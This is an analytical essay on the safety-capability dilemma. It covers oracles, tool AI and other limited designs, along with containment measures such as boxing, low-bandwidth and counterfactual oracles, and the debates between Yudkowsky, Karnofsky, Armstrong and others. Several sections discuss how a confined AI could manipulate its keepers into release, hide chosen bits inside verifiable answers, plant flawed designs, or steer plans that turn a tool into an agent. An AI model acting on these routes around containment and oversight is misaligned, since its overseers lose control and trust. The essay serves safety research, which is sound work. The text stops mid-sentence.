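# The Safety-Capability Dilemma as an Objection to Limited AI Designs

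## The objection and the assumptions behind it

The safety-capability dilemma is an objection to certain proposals for making artificial intelligence safe. Nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI system exactly the goals its designers intend, so these proposals restrict the system in the hope that a mistake in its goals will do only limited harm. Critics argue that however tightly the designers restrict it, the system will be either too weak to be useful or still strong enough to be dangerous.

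A limited design is an AI system whose developers have deliberately restricted its outputs, its effects, its optimisation or its planning horizon in order to make it safer. Critics have raised the objection against five of them in particular:

- An oracle answers questions and does nothing else.
- A tool AI calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result to a person, who decides whether to act.
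- A low-impact agent acts on its own but loses points for side effects, meaning changes to the world that its task did not call for.
- A quantilizer passes over the highest-scoring action and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, a set of actions with probabilities that usually comes from human behaviour and that people trust to be mostly harmless.
- A myopic agent learns from an overseer, the person or system that approves or rejects each step, and gets no credit for consequences further off.

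### Why limit a system at all

Some of the people who press the objection have also argued for limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. He also wrote much of Arbital, a reference wiki. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would presumably plan by searching through possible actions for ones that score well against its goal. If the goal contains a mistake, some of the best-scoring actions will do harm. Designers can try to guarantee that the search returns only acceptable actions, or they can build the system not to run the dangerous search. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky recommends the second course for systems with bounded jobs, which may need only bounded powers. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds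 a practical advantage: a system that carries out one order at a time can check with its user when an order is ambiguous, if it recognises the ambiguity.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a more hopeful case in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He compares training a coding system to write what a particular person would have written with training it to write whatever achieves some goal, including code that no person would think of. Imitation leaves much less room for surprises. Karnofsky guesses that the open-ended system will get more done in a competitive world, but he thinks the imitator might still do a lot of useful work, including researching how to align its less limited successors, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and fixing security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit. He also notes that a system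 that can do safety research can probably do research on making AI more powerful.

### Safety scissors and the one-bit oracle

The objection's main source is *Safe but useless*, a short Arbital page by Yudkowsky from June 2016. He describes an accusation that people make against a proposed safety measure, "This type of safety implies uselessness", and also words it as "any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe". The two wordings are logically equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other.

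Yudkowsky illustrates the dilemma with safety scissors, which are just sharp enough to cut paper and therefore sharp enough to do some damage if the user works at it. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber would make them safer, but they would no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but he says this is no defence until somebody names a very useful thing that cutting clay achieves. He does not prove that every restriction must fail, but puts the burden on the proposer to find one that succeeds.

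The AI counterpart to the foam-covered scissors is an oracle that may report only whether a given theorem follows from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation for most of mathematics. It sends a single yes-or-no bit at a fixed time, which leaves it almost no means of manipulating its operators. It could keep quiet about a theorem it was able to prove, but people could trust a "yes" because a separate program would have checked the proof. Yudkowsky thinks this oracle is probably quite safe. He objects that nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems have proofs, and he suggests that a rock would do as a mathematical model of a perfectly safe and useless agent.

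Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches the same device through a dialogue, partly in note form, in which Alice proposes restrictions and Bob finds holes in them. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob doubts that it would stick to answering, so she seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. The radio waves depend on currents inside the machine, which the AI might learn to control, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. It could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she withholds all information about humans, but Bob replies that it could infer a lot from its own code. She then cuts the answer to a few bits and fixes the moment of delivery, since timing also carries information.

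Alice wants to ask the AI which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob objects that a system with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer events towards a hostile successor. He accepts a design only when the AI can do nothing except submit proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand to a verifier, which outputs a 0 or a 1 and then burns up in thermite. He agrees that this system might work, but it is now useless.

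Alice protests that the box could tell them whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, is provable. Bob estimates that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but MIRI's own field perhaps only a week or a month ahead, since most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems as well, and Bob's earlier fears return, because freely choosing theorems would give the AI many ways to influence how people build later AI.

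Bob's figures are a fictional character's guess about one institute's research. A reader's comment under the dialogue suggests that the box can do more than he allows, because it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any solution satisfies a set of logical constraints. If the AI always tries its best, a user can extract a solution bit by bit, by asking whether there is one that starts with 1 or with 0. Chip designers and logistics firms would pay a lot for a superhuman SAT solver, so "useless" must mean something narrower than "without valuable uses".

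### How much usefulness the objection demands

Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* states the standard as an open problem: find an AI whose constraints make it much safer, and which can still perform some task that prevents a catastrophe. A task might qualify in any of three ways:

1. The end state people want is so easy to specify that the AI has little chance of satisfying the letter of its goal while missing the point. This route also requires a trustworthy way to build low-impact AI.
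2. An agent that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself could do the task, so that nobody needs to worry about its goals shifting as it rewrites its own code. Here too the designers would need a trustworthy way to build such an agent.
3. The AI has so few options that people can foresee everything it might do, and yet among those options lies an answer, which people could not find otherwise, to some challenge that resolves the larger danger.

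The provability oracle meets the first half of the third condition. Its options are few, but nobody has found the momentous answer among them.

One response is that humanity could agree to build only provability oracles. Arbital replies that humanity lacks the coordination to choose one kind of AI for the indefinite future, and that the oracle gives nobody the means to stop others from building a different kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, grant that a worldwide ban on everything except proof-finding AI might work, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* The protection would then come from the ban rather than the proof-finder.

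On this view, a limited AI has to perform a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for an action, done with AI, that prevents others from later causing catastrophe with AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more loosely, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once applied "pivotal" to disasters as well, but by late 2021 they had come to reserve it for events that decisively improve humanity's position. Candidates include running copies of human researchers at enormous speed, or preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify. Arbital keeps the definition narrow on purpose, because an ingenious person can present almost any project as a small contribution to a safer world. A system that cured cancer would therefore count as "useless"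 for the purposes of the objection.

Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin* contains the bluntest version of the objection. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, so the leader has to use that interval to stop them. His usual example of an act that would be enough is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning acts for which an AI could be too weak to be dangerous but still strong enough to keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

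He argues that people cannot perform an act of this kind today because the actors who would resist them are about as capable as they are. The act therefore requires a system that can solve problems people were nowhere near solving, and such a system would not be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a suggestion they heard from senior figures in AI, that a superhumanly persuasive system could talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. If good arguments were enough, people could make them now; otherwise, the system would need a detailed model of human minds and great skill at manipulating them.

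This argument has a gap, because a task that people cannot do now may not require dangerous intelligence. People may lack only time, money or workers, which many modest systems could supply. Karnofsky's security repairs are an example. The two sides disagree about whether such help could ever add up to a pivotal act. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed faster progress on alignment as the act to aim for. Yudkowsky answered that this would take the AI into more dangerous territory than nanotechnology would, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. But he also told Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could make a pivotal act possible, that line of research would immediately take priority over everything else. He has not found a system that is both safe and sufficient, and he does not claim to have proved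 that none exists.

### A form that can be tested

Let r be the restriction level, meaning how tightly the designers have limited the system, with higher values for tighter limits. For an oracle, raising r means allowing fewer output bits; for a low-impact agent it means a larger penalty. Let U(r) be what the system can achieve at that level, and H(r) the risk that it causes a catastrophe. Finally, let u* be the least achievement that counts as enough and h* the greatest risk that people would accept. The safe window is the set of levels that meet both conditions:

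$$W = \{\, r : U(r) \ge u^{*} \ \text{and} \ H(r) \le h^{*} \,\}$$

The objection says that W is empty. It rests on three premises:

1. Tightening the restriction lowers U and H together.
2. The required level u* is fixed, and it is high.
3. As the designers loosen the restriction, H passes h* before U reaches u*.

Given the first premise, we only need to check the tightest r at which the system still achieves u*. If the risk there exceeds h*, the window is empty, because every looser level is at least as risky and every tighter level falls short of u*. If the risk there is acceptable, the window contains that level and the objection fails for that design. Using the same r in both H and U also rules out what Yudkowsky and Soares, in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, call a shell game. A proposer defends the safety of an AI that only outputs proofs, then defends its usefulness while imagining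 an AI with almost no restrictions, which amounts to evaluating H at one level and U at another.

Yudkowsky's own h* is generous. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so the objection does not assume that an AGI must be almost perfectly safe. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* measures risk relative to the alternative plan. It requires a substitute for aligned AI to be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal form of the alignment problem, and to open a clear path to victory if it succeeds.

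The first premise is nearly true by construction if designers can adjust only one thing, such as the number of output bits, since fewer bits mean less help and less harm. But real designers can adjust many things, and might reduce an AI's dangerous abilities while keeping its useful ones. In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a space with one dimension for each capability and looks for a "Goldilocks Zone" where an AI is capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For instance, an AI for drug research doesn't need to know about politics. Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists.

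Yudkowsky doubts that designers can raise one capability without raising others. He told Ngo that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills share nearly everything. Ngo thought that an AI which learned only to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians without acquiring goals about the rest of the world. Yudkowsky conceded part of this: a general system at the level of a dull human, trained only in domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Both men were arguing from their views of how intelligence works, and the red car is an analogy, so evidence from actual systems is needed to establish whether capabilities can be separated.

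The second premise is mostly a claim about politics. If governments could hold back less restricted systems for decades, u* would fall to whatever people wanted from AI, such as cancer cures, and a window might open without any change to the system. Karnofsky expects a lot to depend on whether developers stay with limited AI until they have made the more powerful kind safe.

The objection depends mostly on the third premise, since the other two could be true even if the window is wide. So far, the support for the third premise consists of two failed searches for a counterexample, the dialogue about the oracle and the search for a pivotal weak act. These failures are some evidence, because the people searching had a strong motive to succeed, but they assumed the high u* from the second premise.

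A limited system can fall short of u* in two ways. Task insufficiency means it cannot do the job people wanted from it. Competitive insufficiency means it can do the job, but less restricted rivals do it better or more cheaply and displace it. Scissors covered in foam rubber are task-insufficient because they cannot cut. Karnofsky expects limited AI to become competitively insufficient eventually, since he guesses that systems without limits will end up more powerful, more versatile and more useful.

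## Oracles, which only answer questions

Arbital's provability oracle is an extreme case of an older proposal. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at Oxford University, examined oracles in general in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). In a shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argued that oracles have an advantage over AI systems that act, because their designers have much less to specify. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ. But all the groups would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

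### Confinement and the other precautions

In Armstrong's design, the oracle's computer sits inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and controls no machinery. The builders could surround the cage with explosives that a gatekeeper could set off, and bury it all in a concrete bunker. Armstrong favours crude barriers because an oracle might hack a sophisticated lock but couldn't break through a wall.

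The builders can also limit the oracle's inputs and outputs. They might allow only three answers ("yes", "no" and "undetermined"), or reset the machine after each question so that it cannot pursue a plan across several questions. Restricting what the oracle learns would help less, since a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions alone.

Some precautions aim to catch an oracle that is already misbehaving. If people ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, they can pick a thousand answers at random and check them thoroughly. They have to pick after the oracle has answered, because a system that could spot the test questions might answer only those honestly. This would give a good estimate of how far to trust the oracle, but people couldn't ask the questions they most need help with. They could also ask several differently built oracles the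 same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie would go undetected only if they all told the same one. Designers could also shape the system's motives, for instance by making it value distant rewards so little that it has no reason to pursue long plans.

Armstrong found his survey of these measures generally discouraging. He thought physical confinement was necessary but not sufficient. He still recommended steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, because keeping a system contained and accurate is simpler than making an unconfined one safe.

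### How answers do harm

A confined oracle can still talk to its keepers, and might persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky ran an informal experiment in which he played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would earn ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence about how people would guard a real system, though Yudkowsky had only human abilities. Armstrong adds that a superintelligent oracle could offer its keepers an end to poverty and disease, so even an unselfish gatekeeper would have a reason to open the box.

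A confined oracle can still set traps, for example by giving engineers who ask for a new technology a brilliant design with a flaw they cannot detect. Armstrong also worries about dependence, which requires no deceit. If an economy comes to rely on the oracle's answers, people may not dare to turn it off, whatever it does. Even if an oracle is perfectly honest, its owners could use its answers for destructive ends.

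From here the safety-capability dilemma takes five steps:

1. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. An answer does good only if it changes what somebody does.
3. A bad answer does harm by the same route, when people act on it without noticing what is wrong with it.
4. Making answers shorter or rarer reduces the harm, but it also reduces the good.
5. Therefore no length of answer is both useful enough and safe enough.

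The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Harm may shrink much faster than good as answers get shorter, so we need to know how much each depends on the length of the answer.

### What fits through a narrow channel

An answer of n bits picks out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. One bit distinguishes two answers, ten bits distinguish 1,024, and 20 bits distinguish 1,048,576. Bits add up across questions, so the answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions give 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 20 words.

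Suppose a chemist has a catalogue of about a million compounds, one of which would cure a disease, and needs a day to test each. Testing them all would take almost 2,900 years. An oracle that could identify the right compound would need only 20 bits to specify it, and the chemist could check the answer in a day, which she would lose if the answer were wrong.

We can state the objection exactly in these terms. Suppose people write down a list of 2ⁿ possible answers before they ask. Let h_i be the chance of a catastrophe if they act on answer i, and b_i the chance that acting on it solves their problem. A hostile oracle would choose the answer with the highest h, and a helpful one the answer with the highest b. No single term can exceed the sum of all of them, so

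$$\max_i h_i \le 2^{n}\,\bar{h}, \qquad \max_i b_i \le 2^{n}\,\bar{b}$$

where the bars mark averages over the list. Each extra bit doubles both ceilings, which is what the fourth step claims. But people write the list, and they can write one on which the average harm is far smaller than the average benefit. Say that testing a random compound under ordinary laboratory precautions has one chance in a trillion of causing a catastrophe. Then even a hostile oracle choosing among a million compounds could raise the risk only to about one in a million, while a helpful one could make success certain. The one-in-a-trillion figure is invented, but it shows that a safe window can exist for some questions. The bound covers a single question. An oracle that coordinates its answers over several questions effectively chooses from a much longer list.

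The number of bits matters less if only one answer can pass the check. For example, the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number are each about a thousand bits long, more than any cautious designer would let through. But a single multiplication confirms the pair, and no other pair would pass, so the oracle can only give the right answer or withhold it. If M answers would pass, however, a hostile oracle can hide log₂ M bits of its own choosing inside a correct answer. A huge number of chip layouts can meet the same specification, and the one the oracle picks could have a flaw the specification doesn't cover. The superhuman SAT solver from the comment under Arbital's dialogue would carry this risk whenever a problem had many solutions.

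An oracle limited to short or easily checked answers can find a compound, factor a number, produce a counterexample to a conjecture or identify the most promising of a thousand research projects. It helps much less with a national economic policy or a plan for building the next generation of AI, because those answers are long, many versions would look acceptable, and people may learn which ones are bad only after carrying them out.

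### Removing the motive to manipulate

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to provide useful answers without requiring trust in the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, and release earns it the greatest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore always choose that output. Its keepers could remove its incentive to manipulate them by switching it off before anybody reads the answer, but this would also remove its incentive to be helpful. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe such a system as totally useless, which illustrates the safety-capability dilemma.

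Their counterfactual oracle gets out of this by sometimes hiding the answer. With a small probability an "erasure" occurs: no human ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with zero reward before people read what it wrote. Let F be the quantity it has to predict, o its answer, and I_E a variable equal to 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Its reward is

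$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where S is a scoring rule that pays most, on average, for stating the true expected value, such as −(F − o)². Since only unread answers earn anything, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Escape earns nothing, because escape requires a reader. The answers can be as long as people like.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the actual profit to 7.8. By the same formula, an oracle that scored points for being right after publication would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing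 that figure would raise the profit to exactly that amount. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

The design has drawbacks. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, so an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works gives useful answers only if doctors actually test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. The keepers also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle's forecasts also go wrong when people act on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is an advantage for warnings, since people who ask about future dangers hope to prevent them. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so that no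 real answer has to go unread.

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of permitted answers, all shorter than the shortest message that its designers think could be dangerous. People do read these answers, so a prediction such as "this share will rise most" may come true because the oracle made it. For questions that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice together with one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

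They also show what can go wrong when people use several oracles to get a longer answer. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe and the question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each. This works if people can check the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the finished answer, each oracle may contribute half of a dangerous message. The best questions are those that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

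Both designs weaken the fourth step of the objection because they change what the oracle gains by answering or which answers it can choose from, rather than only shortening its answers. They work only if the system pursues the reward its designers specified, one question at a time, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a very capable AI. The counterfactual oracle also needs an automatic judge that it cannot manipulate. An adversary would probably attack these assumptions first.

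### Whether oracles can compete

Another objection to oracles is that rivals will give their own systems the power to act and pull ahead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in a post, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. In a 2022 note, he warned that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but it is still a clear statement of the case for oracles.

Byrnes thinks a less restricted design will always get more done than a safe one, so at some point society has to agree to stop. He argues that it might as well stop at oracles, which could already speed up science and help people think through decisions. He expects an agreement to stop there to be easier to keep than others. A rogue employee could probably strip the restraints out of a cautious agent easily, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though he isn't sure how much. It would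 also be easier for inspectors to check that an AGI only puts pixels on a screen than to check that an agent has a low enough impact. If the oracle proves too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger oracle or a safe agent. His last argument, which he says he hates, is that an oracle only has to last until better ideas replace today's.

One commenter argued that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent, and that this problem looks as hard as the others. The pixel rule did little to reassure this commenter, because changing the pixels also changes the brain of whoever reads them. Another doubted that keeping humans technically in the loop makes much difference in practice. Byrnes answered that he was assuming honest, non-manipulative oracles, and was arguing only that being uncompetitive is not a reason to abandon research on them.

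So his post addresses competitive insufficiency but does not reduce the risk of harm. Both problems arise in his suggestion that an oracle could help design its successor. A design for an AI is a long answer, and many designs would pass any check that people now know how to write, so this is the sort of question on which a hostile oracle has the most freedom to choose its answer.

### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

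Proofs are the standard example of answers that are hard to find and easy to check, and OpenAI's models produced large numbers of them during 2026. OpenAI published many with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program can check every step. The check confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. People still have to check that this statement matches the intended problem and that nobody has added an extra axiom.

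OpenAI reported ten results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) noted that the Lean files contained no instance of "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step, so Lean had checked all ten proofs completely. The stated computing cost for all ten was about 2,000 dollars, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). According to Scientific American, experts who spent days on the manuscript complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit, a fault Lean doesn't check for.

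The release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. The claims included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Outside mathematicians had not confirmed either proof when the manuscripts appeared, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings. A fixed procedure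 produced most of the results but not the zeta result, and a person edited that manuscript's text for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

About 42 per cent of the main results were formalised in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors, and the first came to light within a day. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn research, explained that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

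Outside checks have gone slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw credited other authors better than before. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports these reactions and says that OpenAI corrected further papers whose errors had invalidated their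 conclusions.

By Arbital's standard, these results don't refute the objection, because even if every proof holds, nobody has shown how the Unique Games Conjecture or a fact about the zeta function would help prevent a catastrophe. They would still be very useful by any ordinary standard. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics. The October papers therefore support the claim that finding proofs is not enough, but only for readers who already accept how much the objection demands.

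The release does challenge Bob's reason for pessimism in Arbital's dialogue, that people would still have to think up the theorems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions the model answered, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. The mathematicians suspect that the model poses problems itself, and OpenAI did not reply when asked. If they are right, AI can supply some of what Bob said was missing, though his fears about letting it do so would still apply. A proof about safe AI would also be only as useful as its formal definition of "safe", and researchers have not agreed on one.

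The case is much less informative about safety, because OpenAI's model was a frontier model that wrote long documents for people to read, not a limited design. Readers can rely on the Lean check for the formalised results, however persuasive the text is, but they have to judge the argument themselves for the others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports worries about the time this takes, and about whether the AI's solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. Arbital's one-bit oracle would have caught the sign error, because its verifier would have rejected the flawed proof. But it would have given mathematicians only a "yes" for each correct proof, with no argument to learn from.

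## Tool AI, which advises while people act

A program can check a proof, but people often want advice in the form of a plan, and no program can check that a plan will turn out well. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested getting such advice from a safer kind of system, the tool. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the institute, now called MIRI, which hoped to build an AI with reliably benevolent goals. He put the chance that such an AI would end in catastrophe above 90 per cent, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also thought the institute had overlooked the possibility of building a tool instead.

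### Calculate, then display

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its likely intermediate results, and which other actions score well. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one to the driver, who can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

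If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to display it. Karnofsky believed this was possible with most software and thought people should picture AGI this way by default. He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which he took to be a system with its own goals that people keep confined. On his account, a tool has no goals. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people. They could even ask it how to give an agent safe goals.

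He had already heard some objections in conversation. Many people assumed that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He suggested that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others pointed out that a planner may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He proposed that the tool treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. People could let it gather more by itself once it had proved reliable in a given field.

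Some people expected developers to build agents instead of tools to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that such reckless developers would not apply the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures against them. This is a fair point against the institute, but developers would still face the same competitive pressure to build agents.

### The search inside the planner

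Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that a planner that only advises, and never rewrites itself, might be the best design. But he thought its builders would face most of the same problems as the builders of an agent, because the two systems would be much more alike internally than in their outward behavior.

Karnofsky had sketched his tool in a few lines of code that loop over every possible action, predict each outcome, score it and report the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can do this for a hard problem, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He compared the task to solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out what a given sequence of moves will do, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that outdid humanity on problems like this would have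 to do original computer science and write its own programs, and it would then have the abilities that make people worry about agents.

Plans are also hard to explain. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might therefore reward the planner for leaving its user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner tells him that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true. Designers could reward good outcomes instead, but then the planner might do best by telling people something false.

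The example depends on what the designers choose to score. Let V be the value of the parameter P in the world that results from some event. A tool of the kind Karnofsky described looks for the plan a that would work best if people carried it out:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} V(\text{people carry out } a)$$

The planner that drove the patient to suicide looks for the message d that works best once people have read it:

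$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{d} V(\text{people read } d)$$

A system that follows the second rule is an agent whose actions are messages. Karnofsky's definition covers only the first rule, so the example does not refute it as written. But somebody still has to describe a*, and a complicated plan can be described in many ways. If designers want a description that people understand, the program has to choose one by predicting how readers will respond, which brings back something like the second rule.

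The two men continued the argument in the comments. Karnofsky said programmers had often solved this problem. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't think the way a person does but has an interface that makes its answers easy to follow. He also expected that the builders of the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, could see why it made its recommendations. Yudkowsky noted that the entry blended 107 algorithms and thought its reasons would be hard to work out. They did not settle the matter. The question matters because showing people a plan protects them only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. The neural networks behind today's AI systems have made this harder, since developers train them on data instead of writing their inner workings by hand.

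### Plans that put the planner in charge

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. A plan that killed everybody would achieve this, but it would appear only as a list of steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. People could judge the plan only by the tool's summary of it, and Armstrong thought nearly the whole difficulty lay in that summary. They could test the tool's summaries on toy problems and spot-check the real ones, but he considered this weak security for plans that might affect the whole future of the species.

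Armstrong also doubted that people could rely on stopping a bad plan halfway. If a plan began with killing Abdul and then Beatrice, people would notice and give up, so the plan would fail and the tool would not propose it. The tool would instead favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. This reasoning relies on the second scoring rule, under which a plan's score depends on how people react. A tool that scored each plan as if people would complete it might well list the murders, and people would refuse to carry them out. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than a free agent, but thought oracles were a more sensible direction for research.

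His other argument works under either rule. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A user asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources the user controls, such as money, energy and social influence.
2. The tool is one of those resources, and for many purposes the most effective one.
3. So for almost any goal, one of the best plans is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it.
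4. The more intelligent the tool, the better this plan becomes.

The argument is about which plan gets the highest score, so despite the title, it does not require the tool to want anything. The plan need not mention an agent. It could be a complicated project that produces one as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that the tool in effect makes the decisions.

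One reader objected that if you ask a tool for a million paperclips and tell it to stop there, it has no reason to create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that a tool which suggests a plan and then stops can still suggest a plan that turns the tool into an agent. He was confident of this in a toy setting, but said finding out how far it applies to real systems was a much longer project. People can reject such a plan if the tool states it openly, so much of the risk depends on whether they would want to.

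### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) that people will choose agents because agents are worth more money and will be more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from the time it takes a person to approve each action. Suppose approval takes up a share h of the whole process, and the AI's part becomes s times faster. The process as a whole then speeds up by

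$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s} \le \frac{1}{h}$$

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good its software becomes. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, even if the agent that takes over is worse in some other respect.

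The person may also contribute less over time. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games from about 2007. In a commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that learned to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

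The intelligence argument opens with a short proof. An agent that does nothing except communicate is a tool. The set of possible agents therefore contains all the possible tools, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool:

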